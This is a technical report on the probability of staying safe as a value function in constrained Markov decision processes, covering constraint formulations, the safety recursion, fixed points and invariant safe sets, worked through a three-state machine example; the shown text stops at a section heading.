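# The probability of staying safe as a value function in constrained Markov decision processes

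## Markov decision processes and the ways to write a safety constraint

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a system in which a controller chooses an action at each step, and what happens next depends on both the action and chance. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s. It is now also used in control engineering, economics, ecology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to good results.

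When random disturbances can push a system into a bad state, a controller can rarely guarantee that this will never happen. It can often guarantee that the system will stay within its allowed states, for an hour or forever, with a probability of at least, say, 0.99. This probability depends on where the system starts and how the controller acts. The expected reward in an ordinary Markov decision process depends on the same two things, and as a function of the starting state it is called the value function. Many methods for computing and improving value functions therefore carry over to safety. Complications arise because safety, in this sense, is a property of a whole run.

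### The model and a small example

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set S of states and, for each state s, a finite set A(s) of actions available to the controller. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier states and actions. The model also includes a numerical reward r(s, a) for each step and a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) set up safety problems this way in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, and most of the definitions here match theirs.

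Take a machine with three states: w (working), d (docked) and x (unsafe). In w the controller chooses among three actions, with these probabilities for the next state:

| Action in w | to w | to d | to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| fast | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| loiter | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

Once docked, the machine stays docked. The model has two versions, which differ in how they treat x. In one, the machine never leaves x. In the other, a repair returns it to w with probability 0.5 at each step, and otherwise it stays in x.

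The last column lists the one-step risks. Loitering has the smallest, 0.05, but it never docks the machine. Going fast has a good chance of docking at once, but its risk is four times that of loitering.

The two versions of x reflect a difference among applications. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, contrast a building that warms to 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C with an aeroplane that crashes. The building can return to its comfort range afterwards.

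### Policies

A history is the record of all states and actions up to the current step. A policy is a rule that gives, for each history, the controller's action or the probability of each action. The most general policies, called history-dependent, can use the whole history. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state.

In the example, "cautious whenever in w" is stationary. "Fast at the first step, loiter from then on" is Markov, since the controller has to know the time but not the history. "Cautious until the first repair, fast afterwards" depends on the history, because a machine in w at step 10 may or may not have been through x.

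Each kind of policy can be deterministic or randomised, and it matters when the controller randomises. It might toss a coin between cautious and loiter at every visit to w, in which case a run that stays in w for long will almost certainly contain both actions. Or it might toss once, before the run begins, and then be cautious throughout or loiter throughout. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, call the second arrangement a mixed policy, in which a random draw at the start selects one deterministic policy for the whole run. A lottery policy is similar, but it starts with one stationary policy and switches once, at a random time, to another.

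### Hitting times, indicators and absorbing sets

The constraint set C contains the states that the requirement allows, and the avoid set O contains all the others. Entering O is a violation. If there is also a goal, the goal states form the reach set R, which is a subset of C. In the example, C = {w, d}, O = {x} and R = {d}.

The hitting time τ_B of a set B is the first step, counting from zero, at which the state lies in B. If that never happens, τ_B is infinite. A run that goes w, w, d and then stays in d has τ_R = 2 and τ_O = ∞. With hitting times the two central quantities take one line each:

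safety probability = P(τ_O = ∞)

reach-avoid probability = P(τ_R < τ_O)

Both depend on the starting state and the policy. Over a finite horizon of N steps, the safety probability is P(τ_O > N). A run that stayed in w forever would be safe but fail the reach-avoid test, because it would never reach d.

An indicator function turns a set into numbers. The indicator 1_C(s) is 1 if s lies in C and 0 if it does not, and its expected value is the probability of being in C. Multiplying the indicators along a run gives

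1_C(s_0) × 1_C(s_1) × … × 1_C(s_N),

which is 1 if every state was allowed and 0 if even one was not. The expected value of the product is therefore the safety probability over N steps. Adding the indicators gives something else. In the version with repairs the machine might go w, x, w, d. The indicators are 1, 0, 1, 1, so the product is 0 while the average is 0.75. The product registers that a violation happened, and the average measures how much of the time the machine spent in allowed states.

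A set is absorbing if the process cannot leave it under any action. Formally, B is absorbing if, for every state s in B and every action a in A(s), the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) over the states s′ in B add up to 1. The set {d} is absorbing in both versions of the example, and {x} only in the permanent one. If O is absorbing, a run that ever entered O is still there at the end, so the last state alone determines whether the run was safe, and the long product reduces to the single factor 1_C(s_N). Schmid and colleagues use this in their 2026 paper. Absorption is also why a long-run average of an indicator can equal a probability. If O is not absorbing, a machine in w may have entered O earlier without its current state showing it. The usual remedy is a violation flag, one extra bit in the state that records whether the run has ever entered O.

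### Constrained Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward, and the controller maximises its expected sum or average. Three ways of adding up are in common use: the total over a fixed number of steps, the discounted total, in which the reward at step t counts with weight γ^t for some γ below 1, and the long-run average per step. The last of these is the gain,

g(s) = lim (1/N) E_s[ r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}) ] as N → ∞,

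where E_s is the expectation for a run that starts in s. For some policies the limit does not exist, and the formal definition then takes the lower limit.

A constrained Markov decision process has several rewards r_0, r_1, …, r_n on the same states and actions. Write V_i(π) for the expected total or average of r_i under policy π. The problem is to

maximise V_0(π) subject to V_i(π) ≥ θ_i for i = 1, …, n,

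with thresholds θ_i that the user sets. A limit on a cost has the same form after a change of sign. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the setting as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low loss probabilities and high throughput, who minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others.

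The constraints change what a good policy looks like. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example. In the left state the controller can stay or move right, and the right state has no exit. Moving right earns a main reward of +1 and a second reward of −1. Both rewards are 0 for staying on the left and +1 for a step in the right state. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must be at least zero.

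Suppose the run starts on the left with probability 3/4. A controller that always moves gets a second reward of −3/4 + 1/4 = −1/2, which breaks the constraint. The only other deterministic choice is to stay put, which gives a main reward of 1/4. A controller that moves with probability 1/3 meets the constraint exactly, at −1/4 + 1/4 = 0, and gets a main reward of 1/2. If the run starts on the left with probability 0.9, the best probability of moving falls to 1/9. So the best policy can be randomised and can depend on the starting distribution. In an ordinary discounted problem, by contrast, a single deterministic stationary policy is best from every start.

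The post shows that, for discounted totals, some stationary policy, possibly randomised, is as good as any history-dependent one and can be found by linear programming, that is, by optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Even deciding whether any such policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. With long-run averages, even randomised stationary policies may not match the best history-dependent ones.

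Each V_i is a sum of terms that depend only on the state and action at a single step, so a safety requirement fits the framework directly if it has this additive form.

### Three ways to state safety

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations in use. They differ in details such as whether the threshold may change over time, but three broad kinds are enough here.

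The most popular kind is a bound on expected cumulative cost. The designer chooses a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and requires

E[ c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + γ² c(s_2, a_2) + … ] ≤ ξ.

This is already a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its close fit with the reward. When both use the same discount factor, a weighted sum of reward and cost is another reward, so the standard algorithms apply. However, the constraint only bounds an expectation. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can therefore commit violations in every run and still satisfy the bound, provided the amount stays within the budget. That may be acceptable for wear on a gearbox, but not for a car that hits pedestrians, and they use autonomous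 driving as their example. A cumulative cost also depends on how long a violation lasts, so one long stay in x can count for as much as several short ones.

A designer can instead bound the risk at each single step:

P(s_k ∈ O) ≤ ε for every k.

Control theorists call this a stage-wise chance constraint. Its strictest version sets ε to zero, so no step may be unsafe. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm's torque limit as a case for the strict version, because exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. It also gives the example of drones that must stay within an altitude corridor.

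The joint chance constraint applies to the run as a whole:

P(s_0 ∈ C, s_1 ∈ C, …, s_N ∈ C) ≥ δ,

or, without a final step, P(τ_O = ∞) ≥ δ. The left-hand side is the safety probability, and this third kind of constraint is the subject here.

A made-up example shows how much the three constraints can differ. Two fleets of vehicles run for 100 steps each. In the first fleet, 1 per cent of the vehicles have a fault from the outset and are unsafe at every step, while the rest are always safe. In the second, every vehicle has an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe at each step. In both fleets, the risk at any single step is 1 per cent and the expected number of unsafe steps per vehicle is 1. The fleets therefore satisfy the same stage-wise bounds and the same cumulative bounds without discounting, but the share of vehicles with at least one violation is 1 per cent in the first fleet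 and 1 − 0.99^100, about 63 per cent, in the second.

The three kinds of constraint are related. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a tight enough cumulative bound implies a joint one. The stage-wise and joint constraints coincide when the required probability of safety is 1, because the whole run is safe with probability 1 exactly when every step is.

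People use the other two constraints mostly because the joint constraint is hard to work with. It is the expectation of a product of indicators, which does not split into a sum with one term per step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the constraint's dependence on the entire trajectory, since standard methods look only at the current state. The paper adds two bits to the state. One records whether the path so far has been safe, and the other equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. A run has at most one first violation, so the second bit adds up to 0 or 1 over the run, and its expected sum equals the probability of a violation. This makes the joint constraint additive in the enlarged state space.

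Constraining the probability of staying safe over a whole run also raises a problem of principle when the horizon is infinite. Schmid and colleagues (2023) note that, under mild assumptions on the dynamics, this probability is zero, so no policy could meet a constraint that requires it to be positive. They give this as the reason why stage-wise constraints are popular for infinite horizons. One way to avoid the problem is to have a safe state that the system never leaves, such as d. For tasks of finite length, they think a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful. The two fleets support this view, since a passenger in the second fleet would find little comfort in a figure of 1 per cent per step.

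### Two meanings of "safe set"

The literature uses "safe set" for two different things. Chen and colleagues, and both papers by Schmid and co-authors, use it for the set of allowed states, which must be specified as part of the problem statement before any computation starts.

Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, call the allowed states the constraint set. Their "safe set", which has to be computed, contains the states from which some policy keeps the system in the constraint set forever with probability 1. They also define a safe set for each lower confidence level. These sets are nested because a state that meets one level also meets every lower level.

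This report follows their usage. C is always the constraint set. The safe set at level δ, written K_δ, contains the states from which some policy achieves a safety probability of at least δ, and K_1 is the almost-surely safe set. Here δ is always the required safety probability. Some authors use it for the tolerated risk instead, as Chen and colleagues do when they call a policy (1 − δ)-safe.

In the example, the working state w and the docked state d both belong to C, but only d belongs to K_1. The machine never leaves d. Every action in w carries a risk of at least 0.05 at the next step, so no policy that starts in w can be safe with probability 1.

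## The probability of staying in the safe set as a value function

When the machine is in w, the highest probability of staying safe that a controller can achieve depends on how many steps the machine must stay safe for. Over a single step, loitering is the safest choice, with a 0.95 probability of staying safe. Over 100 steps, loitering throughout gives a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, while being cautious throughout gives 83 per cent. Dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the last step, finds the best policy for every horizon.

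### From a product to a recursion

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, worked this out for systems that combine continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete ones, such as which heater is on. Their "safe set" is the constraint set C. They start from the product of indicators:

P(τ_O > N) = E[ 1_C(s_0) × 1_C(s_1) × … × 1_C(s_N) ].

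Fix a Markov policy π, and let V_n^π(s) be the probability that a run now in s, with n steps left, stays in C until the end. With no steps left only the present state counts, so V_0^π = 1_C. With n + 1 steps left, split the product into the factor for the present state and all the later factors. The present state is not random, so its factor comes out of the expectation. By the Markov property, once the next state s′ is given, the later factors do not depend on anything before it, and their expected product is V_n^π(s′). Averaging over s′ gives

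V_{n+1}^π(s) = 1_C(s) × Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V_n^π(s′),

where a is the action that π takes in s at that time. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, give the derivation in this form, with an integral in place of the sum. For the best policy, take the best action at each step:

V_0(s) = 1_C(s),

V_{n+1}(s) = 1_C(s) × max_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V_n(s′).

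Abate and colleagues index by time instead of by steps left, so their recursion runs from V_N down to V_0. Counting the steps left lets one pass cover every horizon up to N.

Maximising one step at a time is valid because the transition probabilities are never negative. A higher value at one possible next state can only raise the sum, so the controller never has to accept a worse continuation in one state for the sake of another. Abate and colleagues prove the result by induction on the horizon, using this monotonicity and the fact that raising every next value by r raises the result by at most r. The second fact is needed when no action is exactly optimal and the controller must choose a nearly optimal one, because it keeps the small shortfalls from growing as they pass back through the recursion.

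There is always a best action when the number of actions is finite, but there may not be one when the actions form a continuum. Suppose the controller can set a valve anywhere from 0 to 1, and the risk equals the opening, except that closing the valve completely bursts a pipe. Then every setting above 0 has a safer one below it, but 0 itself is unsafe. Abate and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for every number λ, the actions whose expected next value is at least λ form a compact set, which for a valve means closed and bounded. The valve example fails this condition because the settings that are safe with probability at least 0.9 include everything above 0 up to 0.1 but not 0 itself, so the set isn't closed. Schmid and Lygeros mention a condition that is easier to picture but more restrictive, namely that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action.

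The same calculation works for the probability of a violation, which is the expected maximum of the indicators 1_O(s_k) over the run. Its smallest achievable value W_n satisfies

W_{n+1}(s) = 1_O(s) + 1_C(s) × min_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) W_n(s′), with W_0 = 1_O,

and Abate and colleagues show that W_n = 1 − V_n at every step. Papers that minimise the risk of reaching an unsafe set and papers that maximise the probability of staying out of it are therefore solving one problem.

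### Why the controller needs no memory

Every factor in the product is 0 or 1. Once one factor is 0, the product stays at 0 whatever the controller does. Until then, the product depends only on the factors still to come. The controller can therefore always act as if the run had been safe so far. If the rule instead limited a sum, for example by allowing three unsafe steps in total, the best action could depend on how many the run had already used, and the controller would have to count them.

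Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove this for finite horizons. They show that the highest achievable safety probability is the same for deterministic Markov policies as for all policies, including those that randomise or use every past state. Their proof assumes a compact set of actions and transition probabilities that change smoothly enough with state and action. The violation flag is therefore unnecessary when safety is the only objective, but it matters again when the controller also collects rewards, since those can continue after a violation.

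The factor 1_C(s) also multiplies everything that could follow an unsafe state by zero, so the calculation doesn't use the transitions out of O. Tkachev and Abate (2012) point this out for processes without control in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*. The machine's safety probability is therefore the same whether x is permanent or a repair can return the machine to w.

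### The machine over a few steps

Take x as permanent. The docked machine is always safe, so V_n(d) = 1, and V_n(x) = 0. For w the recursion becomes

V_{n+1}(w) = max{ 0.4 V_n(w) + 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 V_n(w) },

with the terms in the order cautious, fast, loiter. The table gives the safety probability for each first action, if the controller acts in the best way afterwards.

| Steps left | cautious | fast | loiter | V_n(w) |
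|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.838 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.838 |

Loitering carries a 5 per cent risk of leaving the safe set at each step and leaves the machine no better off. Being cautious carries a 10 per cent risk but has an even chance of docking the machine, after which there is no more risk. With one or two steps left, loitering is safer because too little risk lies ahead to justify the extra risk of being cautious. With three or more steps left, being cautious is safer. The switch happens when V_n(w) falls below 10/11, about 0.909.

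The best policy for three steps is therefore to be cautious once and, if the machine is still in w, to loiter for the remaining two. Its safety probability is 0.861, compared with 0.857 for loitering throughout and 0.844 for being cautious throughout. So the best policy must depend on the time, although it need not depend on the history.

Replacing the maximum in the recursion with a minimum gives the least safe policy, and Schmid and Lygeros treat both cases. Over ten steps, the least safe policy is to loiter nine times and then go fast, which gives a 0.504 probability of staying safe. This probability is useful when something other than safety determines the actions, because it is a lower bound for every policy.

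Amin, Abate and colleagues (2006), in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, found the same dependence on time in a model of a thermostat. The room has to stay within a temperature band for 600 minutes, and a command to switch the heater takes effect in a given minute with probability 0.8. When the heater is off and one minute remains, the safest policy orders a switch only near the lower edge of the band, whereas early on it orders one even well away from the edge. With a random starting temperature inside the band, the highest probability of staying in the band was 0.991 for 70 to 80 °F, 0.978 for 72 to 78 °F and 0.802 for 74 to 76 °F, where the heater could not counteract the noise and the drift.

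The policy in that study changed with time only toward the end of the horizon. Abate and colleagues saw this again with two rooms that must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, when the controller can heat only one at a time. Using the first step's decision rule throughout was nearly as safe as the best policy. In the machine example, being cautious at all ten steps gives a 0.83335 probability of staying safe, compared with 0.83338 for the best policy. An engineer with a long horizon can usually ignore the difference.

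### Surviving without a time limit

A run that is safe for n + 1 steps is also safe for n, so V_n(s) never increases as n grows. It cannot fall below 0, so it approaches a limit V_∞(s). In the example, the difference between V_n(w) and 5/6 is multiplied by 0.4 with each further step, so V_∞(w) = 5/6. This limit can also be found directly, because a cautious machine eventually leaves w, and when it does, it goes to d with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6.

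V_∞ can exceed the best probability of staying safe forever. This happens, for example, when the controller first picks a whole number m and the system then runs safely for exactly m steps before failing. For any finite horizon n, the controller can pick m larger than n, so V_n = 1 for every n and V_∞ = 1. But every policy eventually fails, so the best probability of staying safe forever is 0.

Compactness excludes this too. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, state the result, which they credit to Abate's doctoral thesis. If, from some n onwards, the actions with expected next value of at least λ form a compact set for every state and every λ, then V_∞ is the highest achievable probability of staying in C forever, and it satisfies

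V(s) = 1_C(s) × max_a Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

A stationary policy achieves this probability from every starting state if, in each state, it takes an action that attains the maximum for V_∞. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions. The policy does not need to depend on the time left because, with an unlimited horizon, the time left is the same after every step. In the example, the policy is to be cautious whenever the machine is in w.

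The infinite-horizon probability is harder to compute when the state space is continuous. The usual method divides the state space into small cells and treats the value as constant on each. Tkachev and Abate note that the known error bounds for this method grow in proportion to the number of steps, so they are useless over an infinite horizon.

### Too many solutions

The equation for V_∞ does not involve time, but solving it directly is not enough to find V_∞ because it has other solutions. Setting V to 0 everywhere satisfies it, as does any fraction of the true solution, because multiplying V by a fraction multiplies both sides by that fraction. For the machine, the equation at d reduces to V(d) = V(d), so V(d) can be any number c between 0 and 1, and the equation at w then gives V(w) = 5c/6. The correct value for a docked machine is c = 1, but the equation does not require it.

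The safety probability is the greatest fixed point of the recursion among functions that nowhere exceed 1. Let U be any such fixed point. Since U is 0 outside C and at most 1 on C, U ≤ V_0 = 1_C. Applying the recursion to both sides preserves the order, leaves U unchanged and turns V_0 into V_1, so U ≤ V_1. Repeating this gives U ≤ V_n for every n, and therefore U ≤ V_∞. The bound of 1 is necessary because V(d) = 2 and V(w) = 5/3 also solve the equation.

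This also explains why the stationary policy works. Suppose the policy takes a maximising action for V_∞ in every state. Then V_∞ still solves the equation when the maximum is replaced by the policy's action. The policy's safety probability is the largest solution of this new equation, so it is at least V_∞. No policy can exceed V_∞, so this one is optimal.

For processes without control, the equation is linear. Tkachev and Abate show that in this case, if C is compact and the transition probabilities are continuous in a suitable sense, the solution is unique exactly when the safety probability is 0 everywhere. If the probability is non-zero somewhere, the equation alone does not determine it. Whether it is non-zero depends on the sets in which the system can remain.

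Methods that learn from data face the same problem. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) studies deterministic systems and functions that label each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Labeling every pair unsafe satisfies the corresponding equation, so it is a spurious solution. The paper proves that any other solution identifies a set of states in which the controller can keep the system. A wrong solution of this kind is too pessimistic, which is better than being too optimistic, although labeling every pair unsafe is not useful.

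The recursion errs in the other direction. Every V_n is at least V_∞, so stopping early overstates the probability of staying safe. If the machine must stay safe forever with probability at least 0.85, it appears to meet the requirement at n = 3, where V_3(w) = 0.861, but the true value is 0.833. Stopping once the values barely change is also unreliable. Suppose a state has a single action, with a one-in-a-million risk of leaving the safe set at each step. V_n then changes by at most a millionth per iteration, so a program that stops when changes fall below one in a hundred thousand would report a probability close to 1, even though the probability of staying safe forever is 0.

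A lower bound would settle the matter, but starting the recursion from V = 0 gives 0 at every step. Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025), in *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*, describe the reverse problem for the probability of reaching a target in two-player games. There, iteration from below converges to the right answer, but iteration from above may get stuck because of sets of states in which the players can remain indefinitely. They recall a classical remedy for processes without control. Removing the states that can never reach the target makes the solution unique.

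The equivalent for safety is to fix the value at 1 wherever the controller can stay in C with certainty. In the machine example, this means setting V(d) = 1. Iterating from V(w) = 0 then gives 0.8, 0.82, 0.828, 0.8312 and 0.8325. After five steps, the true value must lie between 0.8325 and 0.8378. This works in any finite model, but the controller's designer first has to find the states that are safe with certainty.

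Barrier functions can also give lower bounds, and Laurenti and Lahijanian interpret this method as an approximation to the same recursion. A barrier function B is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on O. If, under a given policy, the expected value of B rises by at most β per step from every state in C, then the safety probability over N steps from s is at least 1 − B(s) − βN.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. For the cautious machine, the indicator of O is a valid barrier with β = 0.1, but the bound 1 − 0.1N reaches zero at N = 10. If instead B(w) = 1/6, B(d) = 0 and B(x) = 1, the expected next value from w is 0.4/6 + 0.1 = 1/6, so β = 0 and the bound is 5/6 for every horizon. This barrier is exact because it is the probability of a violation itself, which nobody knows in advance for a large system. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the example of a random walk that must stay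 between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The indicator gives no guarantee there, while a fourth-degree polynomial found by optimisation guarantees a probability of at least 0.8275.

### Safe sets at different levels

The value function gives the safe set at level δ directly:

K_δ = { s : V_∞(s) ≥ δ }.

When the maximum exists, this agrees with the earlier definition. Abate and colleagues define the same set for finite horizons, call it the maximal probabilistic safe set, and label it by the tolerated risk 1 − δ.

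The nested sets shrink as δ rises and as the horizon grows. For the machine, K_δ is {w, d} when 0 < δ ≤ 5/6 and {d} when δ > 5/6. With δ = 0.85, w belongs to the level set for horizons of up to three steps but not for longer ones.

The safest policy attains V_∞ from every starting state, so it does not depend on the level δ or on where the run began, whereas in the constrained problems with rewards the best policy can depend on the starting distribution.

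In the two-room study by Abate and colleagues, the level sets for probabilities from 0.5 to 0.97 are nested. They are lopsided because the outside air is at 6 °C and the rooms tend to cool. A level set can be empty even when C is not. For the narrowest temperature band in the thermostat study, no starting temperature gave a safety probability above about 0.86.

### Sets that the system can stay inside

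A run that starts in K_δ can leave it. The guarantee concerns only leaving C, so the run can pass through allowed states from which the probability of remaining safe is below δ.

The machine is too simple to show this, so add an approach state a to C. The only action in a leads to d with probability 0.8 and to w with probability 0.2. The safety probability from a is 0.8 + 0.2 × 5/6, about 0.967, so for δ = 0.9 the level set is {a, d}. But a run that starts in a leaves this set for w with probability 0.2, and the best safety probability from w is only 0.833.

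Gao and colleagues call a set Q a probabilistic controlled invariant set at level δ if, from every state in Q, some stationary policy keeps the system in Q itself forever with probability at least δ. They also define an N-step version, which allows Markov policies. The set {a, d} is not invariant at level 0.9, because a run from state a stays in the set with probability 0.8. The largest invariant set at that level is {d}.

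Every such set Q within C is contained in K_δ, since a run that stays in Q also stays in C. The union of two invariant sets at the same level is also invariant at that level, because enlarging a set makes it no harder to stay inside. So there is always a largest one, although it may be empty. The intersection of two invariant sets may not be invariant, since the two sets may depend on different policies.

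To find the largest such set in a finite model, Gao and colleagues compute the best probability of staying in the current set from each state, delete the states where it is below δ, and repeat with the remaining states. For the extended machine at δ = 0.9, the first round deletes w from {a, w, d}, the second deletes a, and the third deletes nothing. Each round requires solving the infinite-horizon equation. Because 0 is also a solution, the usual linear program does not work, so they use a mixed-integer program.

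For continuous states they offer a shortcut, which starts with a set in which the controller can stay with certainty and adds every state from which a single action leads into that set with probability at least δ. The result is invariant at level δ but may leave out states that could be included. For the machine at δ = 0.82 it contains only d, since no action in a or w docks the machine with a probability above 0.8. But {a, w, d} is also invariant at this level, with safety probabilities of 0.967, 0.833 and 1.

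The difference matters for controllers that replan at every step, as in model predictive control, one of the applications Gao and colleagues have in mind. Suppose such a controller must always find a plan with a safety probability of at least 0.9 from the current state. Starting in a, it finds one, but with probability 0.2 it then reaches w, where no such plan exists. From a state in an invariant set at level 0.9, a suitable policy keeps the probability of ever leaving the set, and so of running into this problem, to at most 0.1.

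A level set and an invariant set sometimes coincide. Gao and colleagues model a room that has to stay between 23 and 28 °C for 50 minutes. The highest achievable probability of staying in that range is above 0.98 from every starting temperature in it, so at level 0.98 the whole range is both kinds of set. In 1,000 simulated runs from 23 °C, the least favourable edge on a cool day, temperatures fell below the range with a frequency of 0.015, within the tolerated 0.02.

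## When a system can stay safe for ever

The cautious machine has a 5/6 chance of staying safe forever only because it can dock. Without a dock, if the machine stayed in w whenever it would otherwise have docked, every action would carry a risk of at least 0.05 per step. Under any policy, the probability of surviving n steps would then be at most 0.95^n, which tends to 0. In every finite model, the probability of staying safe forever is positive only if C contains a group of states that the system never leaves under some policy, and it equals the highest probability of reaching such a group before a violation.

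### Where safe runs end up

To see why, we can make violations permanent, which leaves the safety probability unchanged, and fix a stationary policy that attains V_∞. Under this policy the system is a finite Markov chain, so with probability 1 a run eventually enters a closed group of states, which it never leaves and whose members it keeps visiting. No closed group can contain states from both C and O, because the system cannot return from O to C. A run that stays safe forever therefore ends in a group inside C. From any state in that group the policy stays in C with probability 1, so the state belongs to K_1 by definition.

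Conversely, a controller that reaches K_1 before O can switch to a policy that is certain to be safe from there. Hence

V_∞(s) = max_π P(τ_{K_1} < τ_O).

Omidi and colleagues prove that, under the optimal policy, the probability that the system is in an allowed state outside K_1 at step k tends to 0 as k grows.

In the example, K_1 = {d}, and a machine in w reaches d with probability 5/6 if it is always cautious, 0.8 if it goes fast and 0 if it always loiters. The example also shows why violations must be permanent for the argument to work. If repairs return the machine to w, a loitering machine keeps visiting both w and x forever, even though w is not in K_1.

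A simpler version of Gao and colleagues' deletion procedure finds K_1 in a finite model. It starts with C, deletes every state in which every action has some chance of leaving the current set, and repeats until nothing changes. This version depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

### Continuous states

Tkachev and Abate study the same question for processes without control and with continuous states. They call a set simple if it has no non-empty absorbing subset. If C is compact and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state, they show that C is simple exactly when the safety probability is 0 from every starting state. When C is simple, the probability of surviving n steps also falls at least geometrically with n. Let m be the smallest number of steps for which the highest survival probability over all starting states,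 ρ, is below 1. Then the probability of surviving n steps is at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋ from any starting state.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, give a short proof of the main equivalence for systems in which the next state is a continuous function of the current state and a random disturbance from a compact set. Under these conditions V_∞ has a maximum m* on C. Suppose m* is positive. At a state where V_∞ = m*, the value is the average of the values at the possible next states, none of which exceeds m*, so the next state must also have the value m* with probability 1. The system therefore almost surely never leaves the set of states with this value, so m* must be 1. The safety probability is thus either 0 everywhere or 1 somewhere, which rules out, for example, a system whose best starting state has a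 60 per cent chance of staying safe forever.

Wu and colleagues show that if every part of the disturbance set also has positive probability, the invariant set withstands every possible disturbance. Otherwise some disturbance would lead out of the set, and by continuity so would all sufficiently similar ones, which together have positive probability. A designer can therefore look for the set without knowing how the disturbances are distributed. In one of their examples, the state must stay in a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by the absolute value of 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, with d between −1 and 1. This factor is at most 0.9 + r², so the state cannot move outward while r² ≤ 0.1. The points that satisfy this inequality form K_1, an inner disc with 10 per cent of the full disc's area. From farther out, safety depends on the chance of reaching the inner disc,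 and the paper uses sampled disturbances to bound that chance.

When there is a controller, one policy that keeps the system in the subset is enough. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, call such a subset weakly absorbing, and strongly absorbing if the system stays in it under every action. For a compact C, a compact set of actions and continuous transition probabilities, they prove that some policy has a positive safety probability from some state exactly when C has a non-empty weakly absorbing subset. The largest such subset is K_1, and the deletion procedure above converges to it, possibly after infinitely many rounds. They describe K_1 as an "attractor", and if it is empty, the system almost surely leaves C under any policy.

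Compactness is essential. Suppose an insurer's reserve rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4 at each step, and must never reach 0. No set of positive reserves is absorbing, because a long enough run of losses leads from any reserve to ruin. But an insurer that starts with a reserve of 10 survives forever with probability 1 − (2/3)^10, about 0.983. The reserve tends to grow, so the risk per step shrinks fast enough for the total risk to stay small. In a bounded region, the risk can keep shrinking only if the system approaches an absorbing set.

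A system can approach an absorbing set without ever entering it. Tkachev and Abate give an example with Gaussian noise whose strength is proportional to the state. In its simplest case, the next state is x_{n+1} = x_n ξ_n, with ξ_n drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. The only absorbing subset is the point 0, which a run from any other state reaches with probability 0. The expected value of x² stays constant, so the probability that x² ever reaches 1 is at most the starting value of x². From x = 0.5, the system is therefore safe forever with probability at least 0.75, even though it almost surely never enters the absorbing subset. Tkachev and Abate prove that staying safe forever is the same as entering K_1 if C is compact and, for every subset of C, the probability of moving into it varies continuously with the current state. The example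 fails the continuity condition for the subset {0}, since the probability of moving there is 1 from 0 and 0 from everywhere else.

In such cases a small neighbourhood can replace the absorbing set. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes the general method as combining a finite-time problem of reaching the neighbourhood with an infinite-time problem of staying around the absorbing set. Tkachev and Abate apply it to a system with two continuous variables. Their total error bound of 0.232 is the sum of 0.02 from replacing the absorbing point with a small square, 0.112 from stopping after 50 steps, and 0.1 from dividing the space into cells. The calculation took 24 hours on an ordinary computer of the time.

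### A dock that leaks

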